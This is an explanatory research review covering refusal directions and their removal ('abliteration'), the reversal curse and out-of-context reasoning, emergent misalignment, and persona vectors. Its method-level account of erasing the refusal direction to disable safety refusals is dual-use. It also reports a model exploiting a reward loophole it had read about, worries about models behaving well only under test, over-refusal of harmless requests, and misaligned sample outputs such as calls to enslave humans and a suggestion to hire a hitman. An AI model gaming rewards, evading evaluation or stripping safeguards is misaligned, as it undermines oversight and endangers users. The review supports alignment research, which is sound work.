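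The idea of a direction, the way of computing it and the general method of erasing it all existed already. The new finding was that erasing one direction stops refusal across 13 models. The complaint about citation was justified, but the charge of duplication wasn't, at least for section 6.2. The demonstration in the repository is a closer precedent for getting past refusal, but it worked by adding a direction, which Arditi's team had found much harder to get working than removing one.

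Technical evidence also suggests that the two groups had found different directions. Zou's harmfulness direction classified requests about as accurately with an attack string as without one, even though the string made the model stop refusing. Since that direction stayed active when refusal failed, it can't be the one that controls refusal. The same kind of attack heavily suppressed Arditi's direction.

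### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Harmful requests and refused requests are nearly the same set in ordinary data, so a difference in means can't separate the two concepts. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

They compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the fixed markers that follow it. At the first position, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, mainly by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions at the two positions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular.

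Adding either direction could make Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, at rates of up to 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. To separate their roles, Zhao and colleagues followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

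This is good evidence that the refusal direction acts on the reply more than on the model's assessment of the request. The refusal direction might favour "No" only because it is a refusal-like word, but the test with harmful instructions supports the same conclusion. Of the two directions, only the harmfulness direction changed the assessment when subtracted in that test. All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the same separation exists in much larger ones.

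The harmfulness signal may be useful as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues used it to flag harmful requests that a model had failed to refuse, and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a model trained for that job. Of the requests that used persuasion to get Qwen2 to comply, the signal caught 75% and Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. Llama Guard 3 did better on requests to Qwen2 that were hidden in elaborate prompt templates, catching 91.4% while the signal caught 53.5%.

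This is all consistent with the claim that one direction mediates refusal. It suggests that the direction is part of a late step, after the model has detected harm and before it writes the answer.

### More than one direction that works

Wollschläger and colleagues challenge the claim of a single direction more directly. They started from a random vector, rather than averaging activations, and trained it to pass both of Arditi's tests while changing the answers to harmless requests as little as possible. Removing their vectors completely worked about as well as removing the difference in means, and subtracting a fixed amount worked better on average. Bao's comparison of steering methods left open why the difference in means suppressed refusal poorly. These results show that at least part of the reason is how the method applied it.

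They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A cone, in their sense, consists of every vector that can be made from a few perpendicular basis vectors without using negative amounts:

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, with every *λ* at least 0 and not all of them 0

In two dimensions, with basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where both numbers are positive or zero, so it includes (0.6, 0.8). If the cone controls refusal, every direction in it should pass the tests. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions got worse as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 showed no benefit beyond four dimensions.

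An apparent cone of refusal directions could still come from a single direction. A vector that partly overlaps with the true direction will have some of its effect, and even perpendicular vectors can influence each other through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing a direction perpendicular to the difference in means still weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers.

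They therefore set a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one doesn't change the other's size relative to the whole activation at any layer. Several directions nearly met this standard and still affected refusal far more than random vectors did, though each additional direction had a weaker effect. Removing them together also worked better than removing one. In the small Gemma model, removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

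This is the strongest evidence against a single mechanism, but it has a weakness that the researchers partly acknowledge. They trained every direction to produce the same target answers, which they had generated by intervening on the difference-in-means direction. Training can also find ways to control a model that the model itself rarely uses in practice. The researchers showed that changing the input text can suppress one of the independent directions, but not how much that direction contributes to ordinary refusals.

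In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) later found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in newer models too, including Qwen 3 reasoning models. It is still unclear how they relate to the subspaces that other methods find.

### Different kinds of refusal

Arditi's team tested refusals of harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories. These included hate speech, help with crimes, requests too incomplete to answer, requests that treat the model as human, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The cosine similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

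Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect. In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, each of the 11 directions raised refusals to between 92% and 100% on prompts the model should refuse, and to between 93% and 100% on harmless ones. Rates this high leave little room for differences between directions, but Joad and colleagues report that the trade-off was similar at lower steering strengths too. The style of refusal did vary by direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made the model stress that it isn't human, and the direction for incomplete requests made it express brief confusion.

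Their removal results are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, removing the main safety direction eliminates most safety refusals but leaves a third to a half of several other kinds. But on a pooled set of prompts, removing that direction reversed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen 7B, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma 2. These figures fit badly with both the text and Arditi's results, which cover the same Qwen and Llama models. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals.

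This last result supports a version of the original claim despite the paper's title, because the mixture is also a single direction. Joad and colleagues explain the result using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. They found a small set of features shared by all kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to certain topics or styles. They also cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that models refuse a good deal even before chat training. That finding weakens one explanation Arditi's team gave for the failed circuit search, that refusal comes entirely from fine-tuning.

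The most direct test of how many directions are needed to control refusal came in October 2026, in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. Wang, Miehling and colleagues define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably turns it on and off, beyond which more dimensions add little. For refusals that come from safety training, they found a steering dimensionality of one in both models they tested, Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Different ways of computing the direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well.

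They got a different result for what they call refusal in general contexts, where the prompt contains a harmless question and an instruction to refuse everything. Even five dimensions couldn't fully control this kind of refusal. In the Qwen model, removing three or more dimensions also started to make the text incoherent, which accounts for some of the failure. It's debatable whether this counts against the original claim, since a model that refuses because it was told to is following an instruction. That may also be why one mixed direction was enough for most of Joad's categories, which don't depend on such an instruction.

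*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations spread over more dimensions when a model mistakenly refuses harmless requests than when it refuses harmful ones, so removing one direction may not be a good way to fix these mistakes.

One direction is enough to control most refusals of harmful requests in open chat models, though it isn't the only direction that can do so, and it doesn't cover everything people call refusal. The finding seems to extend beyond English. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 14 languages, by a different Wang and colleagues, in which refusal directions transferred from one language to another.

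Model size is a bigger gap in the evidence. The largest model in Wollschläger's study had 14 billion parameters, and those in the studies by Zhao, Joad and Wang had 9 billion or fewer, so the main evidence for larger models still comes from the 13 original models. Arditi and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for the leading proprietary models.

### Adoption and the decision to publish

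Nanda looked back on the project in a comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, probably written around the end of 2025. By then the paper had more than 400 citations, the most of any MATS paper he had supervised, and he wrote that it had inspired at least some research at every frontier laboratory. One of his favourite follow-ups was a paper from Meta on protecting models against the technique. For a time, people commonly named the refusal paper when he asked what had drawn them to research on the inner workings of models. He often met people who wrongly believed it had introduced steering vectors.

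The technique spread furthest among people who modify open models. Nanda counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The word refers to a popular adaptation of the method. Three of the models had more than 100,000 downloads each. The count is based on names, so it may include several copies of the same model, but probably few alignment papers have had so many users outside research.

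Nanda had not expected the paper's influence, and he attributes much of it to the paper's compelling application. The application was a short example of something that is easy to do with knowledge of a model's internals and hard to fake. Anyone can also easily check whether refusals have been switched off, while most claims about what a direction represents are harder to check.

This application raised the question of whether to publish the work. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that they were not creating a new risk, because people could already undo safety training cheaply by fine-tuning, and versions of these models without safety training were already public. They conceded that their method made undoing safety training slightly easier. Nanda thought at the time that anyone who really wanted such a model would fine-tune one, and that one person doing so was enough to supply everyone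 else.

He later wrote that he had been wrong about demand. The method was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and other people wrote good software and tutorials for it, which mattered to hobbyists with few resources. He still thinks modified open models would have been available without the paper, and that its effect on misuse was small compared with its effect on research. He had also hoped the paper would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are. He thinks it probably did, but doesn't know whether anything changed as a result.

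His argument is convincing for determined misusers, who already had other methods, but less so for the many people who adopted this one because fine-tuning was too much trouble. The paper did make a difference to them, and how much that matters depends on what the models can do. Arditi and colleagues judged the danger from 2024 models to be fairly low, but expected that it could become significant in the near future.

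## What did the reversal curse and out-of-context reasoning studies show?

The MATS fellows under Owain Evans studied models through their behaviour, without touching their activations. They started from a worry that a situationally aware model could behave well during a safety test and differently afterwards. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues call a model situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or use. Such a model might also know how the test works, since models train on papers and code that describe safety tests.

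Berglund and colleagues thought the models of 2023 had weak situational awareness at best, so they looked for a simpler ability that situational awareness would need and that they could already measure. They chose out-of-context reasoning, because a model that exploits what it has read about a test must recall that information without a reminder in the prompt.

### Learning a behaviour from its description

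The team invented seven chatbots, each with one task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark replies to a country's name with its calling code, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Quokka always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". They fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of these tasks. They then gave each model a chatbot's name and an input, and checked whether it responded as that chatbot would. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

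The first attempt, which trained models on 300 copies of each description, failed. The largest GPT-3 model got at most 6% right, compared with 2% before training, and the team attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. They left open why paraphrases help. One likely reason is that paraphrases have only the fact in common, so the model can't learn them all by memorising a single string of words.

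The team also added three more chatbots with both descriptions and worked examples, to teach the model that descriptions predict behaviour. With one of the test prompts, average accuracy ranged from 10% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 37% for the largest. The examples didn't help without the paraphrases. Smaller models are also worse at these tasks when the description is in the prompt, which explains part of the size effect. But even the smallest models could recall the descriptions, so their main difficulty was acting on them.

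Accuracy varied widely between tasks. With that prompt, the largest model always produced Quokka's sentence and gave the opposite adjective 70% of the time, but it never answered in German. The Latent AI test, which requires the model to combine two facts, was harder, and the best model averaged 9%. But with one particular prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time on this test, so the ability was real but depended heavily on the prompt.

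The result most relevant to safety came from a small reinforcement learning experiment, in which training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The prompt, written in English, asked for a film review from Pangolin and didn't mention German. The reward was a score between 0 and 1 for positive sentiment, plus 10 if the review was in German. One version of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had been trained on the descriptions of Pangolin, and the other on the same data without them. The version without the descriptions learned to write positive reviews but never found the loophole, so its reward levelled off at about 0.95. The version with the descriptions was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16.

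A model can therefore find a flaw in its training because it has read about the flaw. In this case, the researchers built the flaw and wrote the text that revealed it. They cautioned that even a perfect score on the chatbot tests would not show that a model had a dangerous level of situational awareness.

### "A is B" without "B is A"

Two members of the team, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, discovered the reversal curse while working on the chatbots. After training on a sentence such as "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model did not predict Smith's name when prompted with "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called".

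In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues tested this with facts about fictitious people. In training, some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. They then asked about each fact in both orders. The largest GPT-3 model answered as follows.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
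| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The reverse scores are no better than random names from the training data would get.

A model might have learned the reverse fact too weakly to give it in an answer, so the team also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the dataset. They found no significant difference across 12 training runs on four sizes of GPT-3. This is stronger evidence than the failed answers because training on "A is B" had not made "B is A" detectably more likely.

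Other changes didn't help either. The team varied the training settings, tried Llama models, and expanded the dataset to 40,000 documents. They also added facts about other people, stated in both orders, so that the model could learn that facts are reversible. In another experiment, they trained Llama models on instructions to give certain answers to certain questions. The models got more than 80% right when the instruction gave the question before the answer, but less than 7% when the answer came first.

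The experiment with real people is better known but weaker. The team asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When the team gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it answered correctly at least once in ten tries for only 33% of these pairs. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Cruise when asked for her son.

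The 79% covers all the celebrities, while the 33% covers only the pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so some drop was likely even without a reversal curse. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. To check whether this explained the gap, the team tested the original Llama models, which had no such training, and they were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Berglund and colleagues call the evidence tentative because they didn't know which facts appeared in which order in the models' training data.

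### Why next-token training could cause it

Suppose a training text has the name A followed by the description B. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for this text is

loss = −log *P*(A) − log *P*(B | A)

Here *P*(B | A) is the probability the model gives to B after reading A. The reverse probability, *P*(A | B), doesn't appear in the formula, so this text doesn't directly train the model to produce the name from the description.

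In a consistent system of probabilities this wouldn't matter, because Bayes' theorem links the two directions:

*P*(A | B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B | A) / *P*(B)

Suppose there are 30 equally likely people, and the model gives Daphne Barrington's film a 0.5 chance of following her name and no chance of following anyone else's. Then the probability of the film, *P*(B), is 1/30 × 0.5 = 1/60, and the probability of Daphne given the film is (1/30 × 0.5) / (1/60) = 1. But a language model doesn't calculate its answers this way, and its probabilities for different orders don't have to agree. Some researchers call this the "factorization curse" because the model learns only one of the ways to break a joint probability into steps.

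Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but the update is "myopic" and improves only the prediction the model is making at that moment. The result resembles a telephone directory, where finding a number from a name is easy but the reverse is hard.

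Other research supports this account. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much each training example affected a given output in models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples with A before B had far more effect on predicting B from A than examples in the opposite order. This evidence concerns the models' original training, whereas the experiments with fictitious facts tested only fine-tuning. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who published a few days after Berglund's team, also found that models they had trained from scratch completely failed to reverse facts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* analyses the effect mathematically in much simpler models, including a one-layer transformer.

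The reversal curse largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models three examples of the task, then showed them a statement in one order and asked for it in the other. Nearly every model size scored 100%, and the lowest score was 96.67%. This makes sense because the model can use attention to copy the right name or description from the prompt, without having to retrieve it from its weights.

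Small models can fail to reverse a relation even when it is stated in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave a GPT-2-scale model a sentence such as "The son of Michael is John" and then tested the reverse relation. The model could prefer the wrong name, apparently because it relied on word order.

### Was the test fair, and do other training methods avoid the curse?

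"B is A" often doesn't follow from "A is B", but this objection doesn't undermine the main reversal curse experiment, in which the team intended each description to fit exactly one person. It is still a good reason to choose test questions carefully. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names isn't always a valid reversal. The reverse of "Tom is the parent of John" is "John is the child of Tom", and a model that concluded "John is the parent of Tom" would be wrong.

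Berglund and colleagues also raise a more basic objection themselves. Language models learn to predict what people write, so a model might have inferred a fact without stating it. The researchers reply that people often write the same fact in both orders, so a good predictor should assign "B is A" a higher probability after seeing "A is B", and the models didn't.

An early critic blamed the training format instead, reporting that GPT-3.5 could reverse a fact if it trained on whole texts that weren't split into prompts and completions. But he tested only one name, Tom Cruise, so the training may have just made the model say "Tom Cruise" more often. Berglund and colleagues had also trained on both the prompts and the completions.

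Training on reversed text is a more successful remedy. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names in their normal order. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. They also did better on standard tasks than ordinary models trained on the same data. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

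Other training objectives also reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. On a reversal test with names and descriptions, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the more convincing result is that a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. The curse is also weaker in masked diffusion models, which learn to restore missing words anywhere in a text.

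These results show that the curse isn't a general property of neural networks. It's less clear whether the remedies make models understand that a fact holds in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two kinds of training with masked words on four reversal benchmarks. Models succeeded only if training explicitly required them to predict the entity that answers the reverse question. The models appeared to store the forward and reverse versions of a fact separately, with little sign of a shared representation.

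So the successful methods seem to work by teaching the reverse direction as well. The original claim still holds, but only for facts that a model learns through next-token prediction and that appear in its training data in one order.

It's hard to say how often this still affects current commercial models. Coda-Forno and colleagues' work shows that researchers were still studying the underlying problem in 2026, but it compares training methods and doesn't survey products. Repeating the celebrity test wouldn't be enough to find out, because many articles about the reversal curse mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer and her son, so a newer model was probably trained on the answer in the right order. A model that can search the web can also add the missing fact to its prompt. A fair test would need new facts that appear in only one order, like the facts about fictitious people used in 2023.

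### Facts that no document states

*Connecting the Dots* (2024), a later paper from Evans's group by Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi, Jan Betley and colleagues, tested whether a model could infer a fact that none of its training documents contains. If it could, a developer who deleted dangerous information from the training data might find that the model had reconstructed it from hints. The paper found that models sometimes could, even though the reversal curse seems to suggest that they learn little beyond the literal content of their training data.

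In one task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and a city called City 50337, which was Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't guess the answer from a nearby city. The researchers also added random errors to the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match figures the model had memorised. Across five hidden cities and ten training runs, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. When the models had to choose a typical local food from five options, with the wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

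The hidden cities were all large and famous, which made the task easier. When the researchers hid Ankara instead, the models tended to answer Istanbul, even when given distances to nearby Turkish cities.

Another task required the models to combine many separate observations. Each training document gave the result of one coin flip, and the researchers asked whether the coin came up heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. All the models were more likely to answer 80%, but this tendency was stronger in those trained on the 80% coin. The researchers could use this difference to correctly identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had been trained on. The models had learned about the coin's bias, although they weren't good at reporting it.

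The models could also work out simple functions from examples of inputs and outputs, and write the functions in Python. Some could calculate the input from the output, though they had been trained only in the other direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because models already know how to invert simple functions. Once a model has worked out that a function adds 14, it can subtract 14, but it has no comparable rule for getting from a film to an invented director.

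A model can reverse a fact in its prompt but not one it learned in training. On these tasks, however, GPT-3.5 did worse with examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning. The comparison favoured fine-tuning because it used thousands of examples while the prompt held at most 200, and because the model wasn't allowed to reason in writing. Still, it shows that learning from training isn't always weaker than learning from the prompt.

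GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models, but performance was unreliable, particularly on complex problems. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that time were unlikely to manage the much harder reasoning that would matter for safety.

### Emergent misalignment

Evans and Betley were also on the team that found emergent misalignment, the most alarming example in this line of research. The first paper came out in February 2025, and an extended version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* the next January.

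The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained security flaws, without comments or warnings. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. Its behavior also changed outside programming. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. When a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested that she hire a hitman.

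To measure this, the researchers asked the models eight open-ended questions many times. Another copy of GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was, and incoherent answers were discarded. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Because the researchers chose the questions, these rates don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use, and are more useful for comparing models.

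Three control experiments help explain the result. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code alone wasn't the cause. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but didn't show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused such requests, so their misalignment wasn't just a loss of safety training. The most revealing control used the same insecure code, but in response to users who had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. These models didn't become misaligned either.

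Because the code was the same, the implied intention probably made the difference. Secretly giving a user insecure code is careless or malicious, while providing it for a class is helpful. If so, the model had learned something about the character of an assistant that would write such answers. This resembles working out that City 50337 is Paris, since no single training example states the conclusion in either case. However, a shift in behaviour doesn't prove that the model drew an inference.

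The format of a question also affects how often models give misaligned answers. The insecure-code models gave more of them when they had to write their answers as Python strings. The team also trained GPT-4o on number sequences, including numbers such as 666 and 911, from a model instructed to be evil. The resulting model was most misaligned when the test questions were formatted like the training data. A developer who tests only ordinary questions could therefore miss the problem.

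Other groups have reproduced the effect many times. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, found it after training on incorrect advice in several fields. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because developers are less likely to notice subtle errors. According to Betley and colleagues, another group found misalignment rates of up to 40% after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that this group found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and could cause it with the smallest possible form of LoRA. The same paper found that steering can also cause the effect.

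One early theory was that emergent misalignment came from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Betley and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a Qwen model without that training. The model would only write code, so they put their questions inside a programming task. The version trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate and the version trained on secure code did not, so emergent misalignment doesn't require assistant training. The exact rates are less reliable, because some answers were both insecure code and misaligned statements.

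The leading explanation is that models use the same internal features for many kinds of bad behaviour, so strengthening one through training on code also affects their behaviour elsewhere. The OpenAI researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger during training on insecure code and was then active on unrelated questions. Persona vectors can help detect and counter such changes. This explanation fits well with the one about intention, since a feature for a malicious character could be how the model represents what it has learned about the assistant.

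Neither explains why the misalignment is so uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards, so part of the pattern seems to be present before the harmful training starts. The team also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

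Betley and colleagues found that stopping training early wasn't a simple solution, because the model kept improving at the task as it became more misaligned. Changing the data looks more promising. In OpenAI's experiments, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and further training on a small number of good examples greatly reduced it.

### The fellows' part in the four papers

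The fellows did much of the central work on the two 2023 papers. Meg Tong designed the chatbot tests and ran the main experiments, and Cooper Stickland ran the two-fact version. Lukas Berglund designed and ran the experiments on fictitious people and celebrities. But the four authors MATS lists as fellows don't include Balesni, who discovered the reversal curse with Cooper Stickland, or Tomasz Korbak, who designed the experiment with the German reward. The four fellows also didn't share the work evenly, since Tong and Max Kaufmann had only small roles in the reversal curse paper.

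*Connecting the Dots* also came out of a fellowship, but not through MATS. Treutlein, Choi and Betley ran the experiments in the Astra Fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Evans had the initial idea and managed the project. MATS lists Treutlein as a fellow in winter 2022-23, before this project, for a paper about predictions that influence their own outcomes.

Emergent misalignment doesn't meet this report's conditions. Daniel Tan, the fourth author, worked on it as a MATS fellow and helped create the datasets and run the experiments. But "Emergent Misalignment" credits the initial finding to Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley, two of the three joint first authors, and mentions a fellowship only for Tan. Betley didn't make the discovery as a fellow, though he had been an Astra fellow the year before, which may have helped prepare him for it.

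## What are persona vectors, and what can they do?

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that tracks a character trait, such as malice or a habit of flattery. Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi developed the method as Anthropic fellows in 2025, with Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and their mentor, Jack Lindsey. Part of their motivation was emergent misalignment, in which training on faulty code can make a model malicious. Developers need a way to notice such changes and ideally prevent them.

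The basic calculation behind persona vectors is a difference in means, which Arditi had already used to find the refusal direction. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) added an automated procedure and several uses of the vectors in training. According to the paper, the procedure can in principle produce a vector for any trait from a definition alone.

### From a description to a vector

Panickssery's team had needed hundreds of multiple-choice questions for each behaviour. Chen and colleagues start from the name of a trait and a short description. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, uses the example of "evil", which the description explains as clear, harmful intent toward others. The procedure has four steps:

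1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes pairs of opposed system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also writes 40 neutral questions that leave room for the trait, such as "What is your view on how to treat animals?"
2. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt. One answer to the animal question might be "They should suffer and die", and another "We should treat them with kindness".
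3. A judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The procedure keeps answers to the evil prompt only if they really are evil, and answers to the helpful prompt only if they aren't. This matters because a model with safety training may ignore the instruction to be evil.
4. At each layer, the researchers take the mean activation of the answers that show the trait and subtract the mean activation of those that don't. The result is the persona vector. The means cover every token of an answer, whereas contrastive activation addition used only the letter of a multiple-choice option.

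Chen and colleagues did this for two small open models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also ran some experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. To check the vectors, they used them to steer the models. The evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information.

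### Predicting a trait and tracking it through training

The simplest use of persona vectors is monitoring. Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and paired them with various questions. They measured the activation along the persona vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The larger this activation was, the more strongly the answer tended to show the trait.

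This was a fairly easy test because the prompts openly asked for more or less of the trait, so a vector could pass by detecting only the request. Detecting a gradual change that nobody asked for in an ordinary conversation is harder and more useful.

The vectors also track how fine-tuning changes a model's personality. Chen and colleagues built datasets that cause the three main traits, including some that don't look malicious. A model trained on one of these, which contains wrong answers to school mathematics problems, became more evil and sycophantic and made up more facts. In the forum summary, also called *Persona vectors*, the team reports that personality changes after fine-tuning correlated strongly with shifts along the matching vectors, whether or not the changes were intended. This fits the leading explanation of emergent misalignment, that many kinds of bad behaviour share internal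 features.

It's less clear why a vector computed from finished answers should predict the effects of fine-tuning. The team guesses that a persona is a hidden factor that persists over many tokens, so a model's recent behaviour helps predict what it will do next.

### Why add a trait in order to prevent it?

Chen and colleagues took models that had acquired bad traits during fine-tuning and subtracted the trait's vector whenever the model ran. This inference-time steering reduced the traits but also lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

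Their alternative, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. A model trained on evil answers while the evil vector is active ends up less evil than one trained on the same answers without it. MMLU scores hardly changed. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine and explains that the vector supplies the personality change needed to fit the data, so training no longer has to produce it in the weights.

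A simplified calculation makes this clearer. Let *h* be the size of the model's activation along the evil direction, and *t* the size that would fit the training answers best. The researchers add an amount *α*. A simple stand-in for the loss is

loss = ½(*h* + *α* − *t*)²

Training changes *h* in the direction that lowers the loss, with a strength of *t* − *h* − *α*. Suppose *h* = 1 and *t* = 5. Without steering, the strength is 4, so training makes the model more evil. With *α* = 4, the strength is 0, so *h* does not change. With *α* = 6, the strength is −2, so training pushes *h* below its starting point, and *h* stays lower after the researchers remove the vector.

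In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) looked for this reversal in real models. They measured whether the training signal at one layer pointed along a trait's vector or against it, for six traits in Qwen 2.5 7B and for "evil" in three other models. Without a defence, the signal in Qwen pushed activations further along the evil vector. Preventative steering made the signal point against the trait's vector in every case. Grant did part of the work at MATS.

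The protection was substantial but incomplete. Training Qwen on strongly evil answers gave it an evil score of 91.7 out of 100, compared with 33.3 when the vector was present during training. With a random vector of the same length, the score was still 98% as high as with no vector, and with the sycophancy vector it was 95% as high. If the model simply linked evil behaviour to some unusual signal and dropped the behaviour when the signal disappeared, almost any vector should work, so that explanation is unlikely.

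Grant and colleagues also applied preventative steering to a model that was already very evil. After more training on evil answers, its evil score was 61 points lower than after the same training without the vector. Matching the level of evil in the training data would only have stopped the trait from growing, so the vector must also push in the opposite direction, as in the example with *α* = 6.

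The reversal only partly explains why preventative steering works. When the researchers forced the training signal to point one way or the other along the evil vector, the model learned more of the trait or less of it, as expected. But when they removed the part of the signal along that vector, preventative steering still gave some protection.

### How well does preventative steering work?

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi tested one likely side effect themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, using 20 rephrased conversations about each fact. They were concerned that a model can't distinguish new facts from invented ones, so learning new facts might make it more likely to invent them. They chose the steering strength that brought hallucination back to its original level.

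| Method | Correct answers about the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then inference-time steering | 37% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% |

Preventative steering was clearly the better of the two methods. Chen and Arditi call its side effects minor, but the share of wrong answers rose from 7% to 21%, which would matter to anyone trying to teach the facts. MMLU scores stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the loss.

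They also tested the method on harmless medical data, since developers might want to use it as a routine precaution. Sycophancy and hallucination fell to nearly zero, and MMLU scores barely moved. The fact-learning result is a reason not to rely on MMLU alone here either.

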